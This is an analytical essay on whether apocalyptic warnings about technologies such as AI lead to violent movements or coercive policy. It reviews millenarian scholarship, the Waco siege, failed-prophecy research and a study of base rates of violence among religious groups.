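# Do apocalyptic warnings about new technologies lead to violent movements and coercive policy?

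## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Apocalyptic framing means describing a development as likely to end humanity or civilisation, usually soon. It has a long history in religion, and since the atomic bombs of 1945, scientists, philosophers and campaigners have also applied it to technologies, first to nuclear weapons and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI). Some critics think this framing is itself dangerous because people who expect the end of the world form violent movements, and governments that expect it seek powers they would not otherwise get. Whether a particular warning is true is a separate question, since a warning could provoke violence or do no harm in either case.

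### Who makes the claim

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the case most bluntly in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He took Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserted AI into it phrase by phrase. In his version, the coming transformation of society is the arrival of AI, the dramatic events that alone can change the world are AI bans and airstrikes on data centres, and the purified world that follows is one under AI bans. He also pointed out that California has produced thousands of cults, and that while many are harmless, some end in violence and death.

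He also made a political argument, which doesn't depend on anyone joining a cult. Moral panics exaggerate legitimate concerns, he argued, and the exaggeration helps what economists call "Bootleggers", people who profit from a restriction that sincere "Baptists" campaign for. The labels come from Prohibition. On this account, people who fear killer AI get the regulation they want, and large companies get protection from competitors.

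The people Andreessen describes fit the definition of millenarianism less closely than they seem to. Under that definition, believers look forward to a new world where they will be rewarded. But these people are trying to stop the transformation, and their "purified world" is roughly the present one without the most advanced AI.

The philosopher Émile Torres promoted longtermism for about a decade before turning against it. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defines longtermism as the belief that the effects of our actions on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres's argument starts from hope rather than fear. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023), Torres argues that if people hope for a future utopia of near-infinite value and reason in a broadly utilitarian way, almost any act that protects the utopia can seem justified to them.

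Torres borrows an example that the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström offered as a warning. The CIA learns that somewhere in Germany a lunatic is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of success. The US president must decide whether to kill everybody in Germany, some 80 million people, to be sure of stopping him. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the weapon would kill 8,000 people in expectation, so the attack would be monstrous even if only expected deaths mattered. But if future people count too, and there could be more than 80 trillion of them, the attack would save more lives in expectation than it took. The calculation favors the attack because of the size of the imagined future, and a warning of extinction alone would not produce that result.

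By 2023 Torres thought the worry was no longer hypothetical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, had called for a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing it, even at the risk of nuclear war. Torres had also seen minutes of a 2022 workshop on AI safety at which someone proposed "be Ted Kaczynski" as a solution. Torres concedes it is unclear how serious the participants were.

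Longtermists reject the inference. Anders Sandberg, a futurist then at Oxford, told the magazine Farsight that he had never met a longtermist who condones violence. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* accuses Torres of cutting the words "for standard utilitarians" from a sentence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was working out what one ethical view implies and does not hold that view himself. That is a fair answer about what Bostrom meant, but rereading him can't settle what a reader might do with the arithmetic.

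Jordyn Abrams, a terrorism researcher, makes the most recent of the three arguments in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026). She writes that people who see an apocalypse coming tolerate more risk, and so become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Ordinary moral rules seem to lapse for people who believe they are living in the last days, which is how she interprets the Islamic State's use of prophecy. Her recent examples are the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, and the firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026. She wants AI executives, whom she counts among the main sources of apocalyptic talk, to describe the risks soberly, but she does not ask anyone to keep quiet about them.

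Abrams writes only that the rhetoric "may be worsening" a trend, and her own evidence supports that caution. To show how familiar such thinking is, she cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is about 100 million adults, and almost none of them commit violence over it. Expecting the end is therefore far from sufficient to cause violence, and some other factor must explain why a few people act.

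### Is a warning a cult because it resembles one?

Andreessen's critics complained that he had analyzed the people who worry about AI instead of answering their arguments. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, Point Nine, found that his essay's only statement about the issue itself was that AI has no goals because it is not alive.

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024), the historian Thomas Moynihan agrees that fears about AI resemble religious ones and adds an example. Late medieval theologians feared a God of unlimited power whom no standard of goodness constrained, much as people now fear a superintelligence that does not share human values. A similar dispute arose over the modern idea of progress, which Karl Löwith argued in 1949 was Christian hope for the end times in secular form, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg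 replied in 1964 that progress was a sensible idea that had only taken the place of failed prophecies, and that people then stretched it to answer questions it could not answer. Moynihan similarly argues that the religious parallels are a reason to look for distortions in how people frame the risk from AI, but not a reason to think the risk unreal.

An undergraduate essay, *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, gives more weight to the resemblance between predictions of AI apocalypse and religious ones. Its author is 95 percent sure that the resemblance exists and that it should make the AI predictions less credible, but is unsure how much less. The author still thinks that AI poses a real risk.

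The points above concern whether the warnings are credible. The resemblance between AI-risk groups and millenarian ones matters to the question of violence only if it helps predict how believers are likely to behave, and it supports Andreessen's argument less than he supposes. The religion scholar Catherine Wessinger (2005) writes in *New Religious Movements*, "Most millennialists are peaceful." Even if the resemblance were perfect, we would expect a typical AI-risk group to be nonviolent.

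### Prophecies and warnings

A millenarian (or "millennialist") movement expects the world to soon be transformed completely into a perfected state. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. In the classic definition by Norman Cohn, who studied medieval revolutionary sects, believers await a salvation that is collective, on this earth, imminent, total and miraculous. Wessinger broadened this definition to include newer groups, some of which expect extraterrestrials to bring them salvation in the heavens.

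Wessinger also divided millennialists into two groups. Catastrophic millennialists believe that the perfected world will come only after the violent destruction of this one. Progressive millennialists believe that human effort, in harmony with a divine or superhuman plan, will bring it about, as in the Protestant Social Gospel movement. She reports that several scholars class the Nazis, the Khmer Rouge and Mao's movement as progressive millennialists who tried to make that world arrive sooner, so mass killing does not require a prediction of catastrophe.

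Writers on technology use these terms more loosely. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, applies "technological millenarianism" both to the hope that machines will bring a golden age and to the fear that they will destroy the human race, though the fear alone involves no promise of a perfected world. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that writers on AI also use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposes reserving "existential risk" primarily for human extinction. These distinctions matter when counting cases, because a forecast of mass unemployment may be alarming without being apocalyptic in the sense that concerns Andreessen or Abrams.

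The most important distinction for judging violence is between wanting the world to end and wanting to prevent it. The Solar Temple is a clear case of seeking salvation through destruction. Its members had hoped for a New Age on earth. When that hope failed, they turned to group murder and suicide in Switzerland, Quebec and France between 1994 and 1997, which they saw as a "transit" to salvation on another planet. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, is a clear case of preventive violence. He sent bombs for nearly twenty years because, as Abrams summarises him, he thought that only destroying modern technology could spare humanity an eventual disaster.

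Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about the atomic bomb, explained why most technological warnings are meant to prevent the disaster they describe. In *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, Anders (2019, English translation) writes that the early Christians had a cheerful message because the kingdom of God would follow the end, whereas nothing would follow a nuclear war. Christian preachers had to explain to disappointed believers why the end had not come, but people who warn of nuclear war have to try to prevent it. Hans Jonas, another philosopher of technology, wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," a line quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*. Jonas added that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had turned out well. The reviewer is reminded of the biblical Jonah, whose warning saved a city by moving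 it to repent.

A warning can still be harmful, because some people long for the end and have a motive to hasten it, while others dread it and have a motive to obstruct whoever seems to be causing it. If everyone's life is at stake, those who dread the end may think almost any obstruction is justified.

The distinction is also unclear in some cases. Wessinger describes an "avertive" kind of religious apocalypticism, in which the faithful can still avert the catastrophe. Elizabeth Clare Prophet of the Church Universal and Triumphant, for example, taught that spoken "decrees" could prevent nuclear war. Moynihan observes that some people who fear AI also hope that a safe version would solve humanity's problems for good. They therefore have a promised future to protect, and Torres fears this combination of dread and hope. The older pattern, in which upheaval must come before a new Eden, also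 appears, but the Social Science Research Council finds it in Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who look forward to intelligent machines.

### Three claims, and the steps each one needs

Between them the critics make three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that apocalyptic framing produces movements that seek salvation through destruction. For this to happen, people must hear a warning and believe it, then form or join a group around that belief. The group must conclude not just that disaster is near but that destruction will bring salvation, and someone must then act on that conclusion. People drop out at every stage. If one in ten continued at each step, only one in ten thousand would remain after four steps.

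Preventive violence takes a shorter path, since it needs no doctrine of salvation and no group, so an attacker's ties to a group are easy to misjudge. The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the man accused of the Altman attack a member of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI said in Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) that he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages on its forum. Organisation can also restrain extremism. Holly Elmore of PauseAI told Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that the group vets its volunteers and controls its messaging to keep extreme views out. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarm, agrees that Elmore never advocates violence but objects that she is "raising the stakes about doom". That objection concerns the first two steps, while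 the dispute is over whether the later ones follow.

Another claim is that apocalyptic framing makes coercive policy acceptable. Political scientists call the mechanism securitisation: somebody presents an issue as a threat to survival, and an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. On this account, a warning reaches people with power, someone proposes a measure, and the government adopts it and uses coercion it would not have used otherwise. The wider public need not believe the warning. If Andreessen is right about Bootleggers, a few people who stand to gain can get a measure adopted while sincere believers provide the public justification. Apocalyptic warnings can also target opponents of technology, as when the investor Peter Thiel lectured on a coming antichrist who opposes it. Coercion alone is weak evidence for the claim, because coercive measures such as quarantine are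 sometimes right. A critic has to show that the framing produced harsher measures than the danger called for.

The remaining claim, that apocalyptic framing causes other social harm, covers several complaints. The most common is distraction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records the complaint that speculative framing draws analysis away from present dangers. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* makes a similar complaint about climate change, that people who think the world will end soon have little reason to protect it for later. Its evidence is a 2014 poll in which 28 percent of white evangelicals, compared with 50 percent of all Americans, held human activity responsible for climate change. But many evangelicals do not expect the world to end soon, and the two groups also differ in their politics. A critic would have to show that attention or effort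 shifted away from a problem, that the framing caused the shift, and that the neglected problem got worse.

### What "predicts" requires

Tan called the attack on Altman's home the "predictable endpoint" of an ideology. Taken literally, this is a strong claim, and we can specify fairly precisely what evidence it would need.

Researchers have to choose cases for their apocalyptic framing, whatever happened afterwards. A researcher who starts with notorious massacres and finds prophecies behind them has selected on the outcome, and learns how often violent groups were apocalyptic. The critics' claim depends on how often apocalyptic groups were violent, which can be a very different number. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 groups are apocalyptic, and 20 of the 10,000 turn violent, including 16 apocalyptic ones. Then 80 percent of the violent groups are apocalyptic, but only 1.6 percent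 of the apocalyptic groups are violent.

The published record is skewed toward dramatic cases. Wessinger notes that most scholarly writing on millennialism deals with the catastrophic kind, because it is prone to failed prophecies and horrifying violence. Scholars are less likely to write a book about a group that waited quietly, revised its predicted date and took up charitable work.

The claim also needs a comparison group. In the invented example, 4 of the 9,000 other groups turned violent, or about 0.04 percent, which makes the apocalyptic groups some 36 times as likely to do so. That would be a real finding, and the police might want to know it. It would still be wrong to tell them that an apocalyptic group is probably dangerous, because more than 98 in 100 are not, so both sides of the argument can plausibly cite the same table.

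The hardest part is separating the effects of the rhetoric from the effects of the events that prompted it. A frightening technology may produce both frightening talk and angry people, with neither causing the other. Robert Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, suggests another cause of the anger. He argues that rich and powerful people are visibly keeping AI regulation off the political agenda, and he sees no reason to think Yudkowsky's arguments influenced the attacker more than the perception that such arguments cannot get a fair hearing. Wright admits that he is speculating. He also argues that a writer is not morally responsible for violence he neither espoused nor meant to encourage, though it is legitimate to ask whether his words made it more likely.

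To choose between the two explanations, researchers could compare places or periods in which the same technology arrived with different amounts of apocalyptic talk, or run experiments that give some people an apocalyptic message and others a plain one. Softer language from AI executives should reduce the number of attacks if Abrams is right about the cause, but would leave the grievance unchanged if Wright is right.

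## Theories of why expecting the end might lead to violence

The oldest theories of millenarian violence attribute it to upheaval, which makes people ready to believe a prophet who says the world is ending and tells them whom to blame. Later theories attribute it to the group's leader and hopes, or to its quarrels with police, reporters and former members. Apocalyptic belief plays some part in all of these theories, but how large a part varies, and that affects what effect a public warning could be expected to have.

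### Upheaval and disaster

In *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, Cohn (1957) studied the rootless poor of Europe between the eleventh and sixteenth centuries. They got their prophecies from would-be messiahs, many of them former members of the lower clergy, who taught that the poor were the Saints and would exterminate the Jews, the clergy or the rich, then live in a kingdom without suffering or sin. The followers of these prophets wanted a massacre that would cleanse the world, unlike ordinary peasant rebels, whose aims were limited and local.

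Cohn thought insecurity made people receptive to prophecy. CDAMM's *Norman Cohn* lists the conditions he had in mind, among them overpopulation, precarious work, the breakdown of traditional social groups and a loss of trust in institutions. Among people living in such conditions, a plague, a famine or a call for a crusade could set off violence. If he is right, a prophecy will be much more dangerous among uprooted people than among comfortable ones. Cohn contrasts the violent sects with the thirteenth-century Franciscan Spirituals, who came mainly from noble and merchant families. They too expected a new age, but they imagined it as one of prayer and voluntary poverty, and many gave up great wealth. The contrast is suggestive but hardly a test of the theory, because the Spirituals differed from the violent sects in what they prophesied as well as in how they lived.

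Cohn saw the same fantasy in Nazism and Soviet communism, each of which promised to transform the world by eliminating a category of people. According to a British Academy memoir, nothing in the book caused more offence than his apparently equating the two. He also compared the believers' thinking to a paranoid delusion, but late in life he decided that psychoanalysis could not explain social phenomena. The part of his theory about insecurity does not depend on psychoanalysis.

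In *Disaster and the Millennium* (1974), the political scientist Michael Barkun treated millenarian movements as consequences of local disasters, in modern as well as preindustrial societies. *Crucible of the Millennium* (1986) covers the natural and economic disasters behind the Millerites, Americans who expected Christ to return in the 1840s. If Barkun is right, movements should appear where people have already lived through a catastrophe, and a forecast of a future one should rarely be enough to start them. But he was explaining why movements form, not why they become violent. The Millerites did not turn to violence when Christ failed to appear.

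### Forcing the end, or saving a failing hope

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied believers who stop waiting for the end of the world and try to bring it about. His case was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the title of his 1999 book, *Destroying the World to Save It*, summarizes the group's reasoning. On this view, believers are more likely to turn to violence if they think they must end the world themselves than if they expect God to do it.

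Wessinger agrees that this difference matters, but she explains the Tokyo attack another way. In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), she writes that the attack's immediate purpose was to prevent a massive police raid on Aum's communes, though the group did hope to start Armageddon eventually.

Her general theory centers on a group's "ultimate concern", the goal its members value most, sometimes above their own lives. A group that believes in catastrophic millennialism is likely to turn violent when its members feel persecuted and also see that goal becoming harder to reach. She calls such groups fragile. Their leaders often cause their weaknesses. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, demanded an impossible number of monastic recruits, and Jim Jones of the Peoples Temple became addicted to drugs before more than 900 people died at his settlement in Guyana in 1978. Assaulted groups, such as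 the Branch Davidians at Waco, are attacked by police who think they are dangerous. Revolutionary groups hold a doctrine that calls for violence against the existing order.

Wessinger classifies each group by who started the violence and why, so the label comes after the violence. She also allows that a group can be fragile, revolutionary and under assault at once. Her typology is therefore of limited use for predicting which groups will be dangerous.

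Wessinger's theory does yield practical advice, and she had a chance to give some in 1996. The Montana Freemen, an armed group that wanted to overthrow the federal government, were in an 81-day standoff with the FBI. She and other scholars urged the agents to keep the siege low-key and to offer terms that the Freemen could accept without abandoning their goal. The Freemen came out, believing they were only moving their fight into the federal courts. A single case can't show that the advice caused the peaceful ending, but here guns and a doctrine of violent revolution were not enough to produce a battle.

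Wessinger also thinks that a group's beliefs about the end change with its circumstances. Groups may come to expect a gentler transition if they prosper and a more violent one if they are persecuted. Extreme prophecies in a besieged group may therefore be partly a result of the siege.

### The leader or the opponents

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter and the sociologist John Hall studied nearly the same disasters but emphasised different causes. The sociologist David Bromley summarises both theories in *New Religious Movements and Violence* (2005).

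Galanter drew on the Peoples Temple, the Branch Davidians, Aum and Heaven's Gate, a group whose members killed themselves in California in 1997. He found that each group was isolated, so nobody outside could correct its view of events. Each had a grandiose and paranoid leader who feared rivals and kept his followers feeling under siege so that they would stay loyal. Each also regulated its members' lives closely. His last condition is government mismanagement, meaning that officials failed to stop illegal activity early.

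Hall, Philip Schuyler and Sylvaine Trinh added the Solar Temple to these four cases in *Apocalypse Observed* (2000). They accept that an apocalyptic outlook, a charismatic leader, tight control and isolation can make a group prone to violence, but they argue that the violence itself comes from conflict between the group and its opponents. The conflict may escalate into what they call a "warring apocalypse", fought against a coalition of opponents, officials and journalists. Or the group may flee its opponents through collective suicide, which its members understand as a passage to another realm.

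Galanter's theory suggests that officials should step in sooner, while Hall's suggests that stepping in may start the war the group expects. Heaven's Gate fits Hall's theory poorly, because its members had largely escaped conflict with the authorities and the public ignored or ridiculed their final warning. Waco is hard to explain with Galanter's theory, since officials there intervened extensively.

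Bromley's own theory allows for both kinds of case. A conflict begins as latent tension, when a group's way of life contradicts that of the surrounding society but the two sides have little to do with each other. It becomes nascent conflict when particular disputes arise and each side finds the other troublesome, and intensified conflict when both sides gather allies and come to regard each other as dangerous. Either side can compromise or withdraw at any stage, and most conflicts end early. A few reach a "dramatic denouement", in which one or both sides decide that they cannot coexist. They then choose "exodus", which can mean mass suicide, or "battle". The state may be the side that makes this decision.

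Secrecy and the loss of mediators push a conflict towards that point, so the theory predicts that mediators should prevent violence. Bromley and Melton's *Violence and Religion in Perspective* (2002), the opening chapter of a volume they edited, mentions the Church Universal and Triumphant as an example. Tension between the church and federal authorities was growing until negotiation defused it.

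### Waco through Bromley's stages

The Branch Davidians began in 1929 as an offshoot of the Seventh-day Adventists, a church that expected the end of the world. They lived in relative obscurity for more than fifty years, during which tension stayed latent and nobody fought over the belief. This is important evidence about whether expecting the end leads to violence.

Nascent conflict began when David Koresh started teaching in 1989 that he must father children with women of the community to found a line that would rule the world. Some of the women were other members' wives, and some of the daughters he chose were minors. Several members left. Relatives, former members and some of Koresh's past sexual partners formed a coalition against him and complained to the media and to state and federal agencies. The teaching gave the authorities legal grounds to intervene, regardless of what they thought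 of his prophecies.

Texas child protection officials then investigated the Davidians but could not document abuse. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) suspected weapons violations and sent in an undercover agent, whom the Davidians soon identified. According to Bromley, the bureau also wanted a high-profile operation to help it fend off budget cuts, and Koresh's opponents fed it false information about drug manufacturing and a potential mass suicide. Hall, as Bromley and Melton report, traces the talk of mass suicide to Jonestown and argues that it helped persuade the ATF to force its way in. The forecast of catastrophe that helped to justify coercion at Waco was therefore a forecast about the Davidians, which officials believed.

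The raid on February 28, 1993 killed four agents and several Davidians. Koresh's followers had expected the apocalypse to begin with an attack on them, so the raid seemed to prove him right. They believed they had reached the "Fifth Seal" of the Book of Revelation, in which Babylon kills some of the faithful and, after a waiting period, the rest. The FBI took over and besieged the building for 51 days. It cut off the utilities, surrounded the building with armored vehicles, and aimed loud noise and bright lights at it around the clock. Wessinger writes that agents also increased this pressure each time some Davidians came out, which punished the group for doing what the agents wanted.

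Two Bible scholars, Phillip Arnold and James Tabor, tried to mediate through a radio broadcast aimed at the Davidians. They used Revelation to argue that the waiting period would be longer than a few months and that Koresh should come out to spread his message. On April 14 Koresh wrote that he would surrender once he had finished a short book on the Seven Seals. Two days later he told the FBI that he had completed the section on the first seal. Wessinger reports that FBI agents did not tell Attorney General Janet Reno about this promise when she asked whether there was any reason to keep waiting. On April 19 the FBI attacked with tanks and tear gas, and 74 people, including 23 children, died in the fire that followed.

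Belief contributed a good deal to this outcome. It gave Koresh the authority to demand other men's wives and daughters, made the raid look like the fulfilment of prophecy, and made death at the hands of Babylon acceptable. The authorities also contributed by raiding the group, putting pressure on it during the siege and deciding to stop waiting. It is uncertain whether Koresh would have kept his word. A survivor escaped the fire with a disk containing Koresh's text on the First Seal. Wessinger takes this as proof of his sincerity, but it shows only that he had started the book. Scholars who agree that officials made serious mistakes still describe the ending differently. Wessinger writes of an assaulted group, while Bromley and Melton list the deaths as "murder-suicides".

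### When a prophecy fails

At Waco, events seemed to confirm the prophecy. More often, the predicted date passes and nothing happens. For decades, most accounts of what believers do next have relied on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said extraterrestrials had told her that a great flood would come on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful beforehand. When neither came, Martin announced a new message, that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity now sought it and looked for converts. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict. He argued that people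 who had given up much for the belief, and who had one another's support, eased the discomfort by persuading others.

*Violence and New Religious Movements*, an article about the Peoples Temple and Aum, extends the idea to explain killing. If the predicted end does not come, believers may conclude they have been called to bring it about, especially if they also feel that enemies are closing in.

The evidence for this argument now looks weak. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) examined Festinger's newly unsealed papers and found that the group had been seeking converts well before December 21. For instance, one of Martin's followers sent a letter to more than fifty editors and publishers. Festinger and his colleagues wrote that no one published it, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a magazine. The researchers also helped produce the reaction they recorded. Martin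 regarded Riecken, one of the researchers, as a spiritual authority. After the saucers failed to come, he mocked her first explanation and walked out of the house, then returned and announced that his doubts were gone. She wrote the message about the flood only after that. Within months, she was telling a UFO magazine that she had never really expected a saucer to pick her up, and the group dissolved.

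In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, says Kelly focuses too narrowly on the search for converts. Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed, and Gulyas doubts that the flaws in this one study seriously weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance. He may well be right, since the theory does not rest on Martin alone. But there is less support for the claim that groups usually survive a failed prophecy and grow more fervent. Kelly cites four later studies, two of them about Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failure reduced recruitment or did not increase it. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), he also finds that the most common outcome in the published cases is the end of the group, even though surviving groups are easier to study.

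If disappointed believers mostly drift away, a failed prophecy will seldom lead to violence in the way *Violence and New Religious Movements* describes. It may still do so where people cannot leave. Wessinger singles out Jonestown and Aum, the two cases the article relies on, as extreme examples of groups that used coercion to keep their members.

### What a public warning supplies

Most of the theories hold that apocalyptic belief leads to violence only in combination with other factors, usually isolation, a dominating leader or a confrontation. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) attributes Aum's attack to apocalyptic beliefs coupled with a charismatic leader fixated on enemies. In *Sources of Volatility in Religious Movements*, a chapter in Bromley and Melton's volume, the sociologist of religion Thomas Robbins suggests that apocalyptic views,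 charismatic leadership and a closed, all-controlling community may be "necessary but not sufficient" for the most spectacular violence. He adds that many peaceful groups share these features, including some of the same combinations.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hall and Bromley built their theories on the same five violent episodes and Galanter used four of them. Wessinger did better by including the Freemen and Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group in Texas that stayed peaceful after its prophecy failed in 1998. But scholars chose most of these cases because people had died in them.

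Subject to that caution, when scientists or a company announce that a technology might destroy humanity, they create the expectation of catastrophe but usually meet few of the other conditions. Bromley defines a charismatic leader as someone whom followers believe to have access to an unseen source of authority, such as revelation. Scientists appeal to evidence that other scientists can dispute. People who read the warning in a newspaper keep their jobs and families, will probably read a rebuttal the following week, and have not been promised a better world after the disaster.

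Cohn and Barkun would look for the danger in the upheaval that a new technology causes. On their theories, we should expect unrest if the technology takes away people's work and breaks up their communities, whether or not anyone has issued a warning. A prophet might still use a warning to tell the victims whom to attack.

Warnings come closer to the dangerous pattern when they name particular people as the destroyers of humanity, because nearly all of these theories involve an enemy. Campaigners who believe that everyone will die and see governments doing nothing also meet half of Wessinger's formula, because the goal they care about most is failing. If officials treated peaceful campaigners as a menace, the campaigners could come to feel persecuted, which is the other half. In Bromley's terms, the officials would be moving the conflict up a stage.

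The theories explain much less about people who act alone. Bromley and Melton cover only collective violence, committed in the name of a movement or a state agency. A public warning does not supply a leader or a compound, which is a reason to doubt that it will produce another group like Aum. But preventive violence requires neither, so their absence offers little reassurance that a warning won't lead to it.

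## How often apocalyptic groups turn violent

We can learn how often apocalyptic belief leads to violence only by counting the groups that stayed peaceful as well as the famous violent ones. Few researchers have tried, and their figures are rough.

### The available count

Bromley reports in *New Religious Movements and Violence* that more than 2,000 religious groups operate in the United States, about half of them founded since 1960, and that fewer than two dozen groups have had a homicide or suicide incident with multiple deaths since the 1970s. Dividing 24 by 2,000 gives a base rate of 1.2 percent.

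The two numbers describe different populations. The 2,000 groups were active in the United States when Bromley was writing. The violent episodes he discusses include some in Japan, Switzerland and Uganda, and some of the groups involved, such as the Peoples Temple, had dissolved long before. Bromley and Melton also compare cases from several countries with the American total, although they add that a "much larger number" of groups exist in Europe, Asia and Africa. Including those groups would lower the rate, and so would including American groups that formed after 1970 and broke up without violence.

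The rate depends on which groups are counted. If we compare the violent groups only with the thousand or so founded since 1960, it doubles to 2.4 percent, though that comparison is unfair too, because one of the violent groups, the Branch Davidians, dates from 1929. Inform, a British charity that collects information on minority religions, has more than 5,000 files on different movements, according to Hippert and Harvey's *Factsheet*. Using those files as the denominator would lower the rate to about 0.5 percent, but Inform's list is also incomplete, and it includes almost any group concerned with the meaning of life. A reasonable guess is that about one group in a hundred had a deadly incident over roughly three decades.

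The rate also depends on what counts as violence. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian guru with a commune in Oregon, poisoned some 750 people with salmonella. Nobody died, so the group would not meet Bromley's criterion, which requires only that people died. The criterion does cover groups that outsiders attacked, if people died.

None of these figures is specific to apocalyptic groups. Bromley does not estimate how many of the 2,000 groups expect the world to end soon, or how many of the two dozen expected it to.

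### Peaceful believers and what they prove

Bromley thinks that apocalyptic belief "probably" does not predict violence. He cites the Seventh-day Adventists, Jehovah's Witnesses and many other conservative Christian denominations, which hold such beliefs but show no tendency towards violence. The Witnesses, who numbered more than 8.6 million in 2020 according to Hippert and Harvey, teach that Armageddon is fast approaching. In *Millennialism and Violence?*, a 2017 panel discussion from the Religious Studies Project, the sociologist Eileen Barker pointed out that Witnesses in South Korea had gone to prison for refusing military service.

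These examples show that people can expect the end of the world for generations without hurting anyone. But Bromley does not compare apocalyptic groups with other groups, so the examples don't show that the belief fails to predict violence. He makes the same mistake when he cites Billy Graham and Martin Luther King as evidence that charismatic leadership does not make a group violent.

He does think, more narrowly, that groups that expect an imminent catastrophe are more likely to end up in a hostile standoff with society, while groups that expect gradual change tend to be calmer. This is close to Wessinger's distinction between catastrophic and progressive millennialists. If he is right, the term "apocalyptic groups" combines a few risky groups with many harmless ones.

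The rate of violence also depends on whether we count groups or people. Jehovah's Witnesses, who number in the millions, and Heaven's Gate, in which 39 people died, each count as one group. If we count believers instead, the share who take part in violence is tiny. Critics of apocalyptic warnings worry about what happens to the people who hear them, so counting people is probably more relevant to their concern.

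### The Taylor and Struve study

*Triggers of Violence in New Religious Movements* (Taylor and Struve, 2012), a master's thesis by two US Air Force officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, is the most direct attempt to compare violent and nonviolent groups. Taylor and Struve wanted a model that a government could use to judge whether a young movement might turn violent. They took 52 movements active since 1945 from two university databases and classed eight as violent: Aum Shinrikyo, the Branch Davidians, the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate, the Solar Temple, the Ugandan Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God, the Nation of Yahweh and MOVE, a Philadelphia group. They then scored every movement from 0 to 5 on ten traits that earlier writers had associated with violence.

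| Trait | Average, 8 violent groups | Average, 44 nonviolent groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic denouements | 4.00 | 0.11 |
| Strict rules and high commitment | 3.88 | 0.93 |
| Apocalyptic teachings | 3.75 | 0.82 |
| Isolation | 3.63 | 0.75 |
| Supernaturalism | 4.13 | 1.75 |
| Group fragility | 2.88 | 0.52 |
| Charismatic leader | 4.25 | 2.05 |
| Leader's absolute authority | 3.13 | 1.18 |
| Repression by the state | 1.75 | 0.93 |
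| New religion or teachings | 3.00 | 2.27 |

All but the last two differences were statistically significant. The difference in apocalyptic teachings is the third largest and appears to contradict Bromley.

Its reliability depends on the scoring, which Taylor and Struve call subjective and the biggest limitation of their study. They set the scale with four groups, three violent (Aum, the Davidians and the Peoples Temple) and one nonviolent (Scientology), and scored the other 48 by comparison. When they assigned the scores, they knew which groups had killed people. Some of the scores are strange. The Davidians get only 2 out of 5 for state repression despite the raid and siege at Waco, while Scientology gets 4.

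Leaving out the three violent benchmark groups partly tests how much the groups that defined the scale affect the result. Those three each scored 5 for apocalyptic teachings. The other five violent groups average 3.0, still well above 0.82, so the gap shrinks but does not disappear.

A more serious problem is that some of the traits are defined partly by the outcome. Taylor and Struve took the term "dramatic denouements" from Bromley's theory of escalating conflict and define it as a climax in which a group acts out violently, so it is not surprising that violent groups scored high on it. The apocalyptic score has the same problem to a lesser degree. A group scored higher if it took drastic measures to prepare for the end or to start it, which is why Aum, the Davidians and the Peoples Temple got 5s. A peaceful group with an equally frightening prophecy would have scored lower because it was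 peaceful.

The choice of groups also matters. Taylor and Struve left out sects, meaning offshoots of existing religions, but kept the Davidians as a borderline case. Their sample therefore includes the violent offshoot of Adventism but not the peaceful church it came from. It also omits Jehovah's Witnesses. Adding the Adventist church and Jehovah's Witnesses with the maximum score would raise the nonviolent average only to 1.0. But many smaller Christian bodies hold similar beliefs, and the list includes followers of the wellness author Deepak Chopra and a church devoted to file sharing. The sample also classes Synanon and the Hare Krishnas as nonviolent, although Synanon sent a squad of members after its critics and defectors, and members of a West Virginia branch of the Hare Krishnas committed two murders in the 1980s.

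Taylor and Struve's practical conclusion needs the most correction. Their software linked groups that shared at least 75 percent of their traits, and all eight violent groups fell into a cluster with seven nonviolent ones. From this and a second, similar analysis, they concluded that a new movement whose scores put it in the cluster has at least a 50 percent chance of becoming violent.

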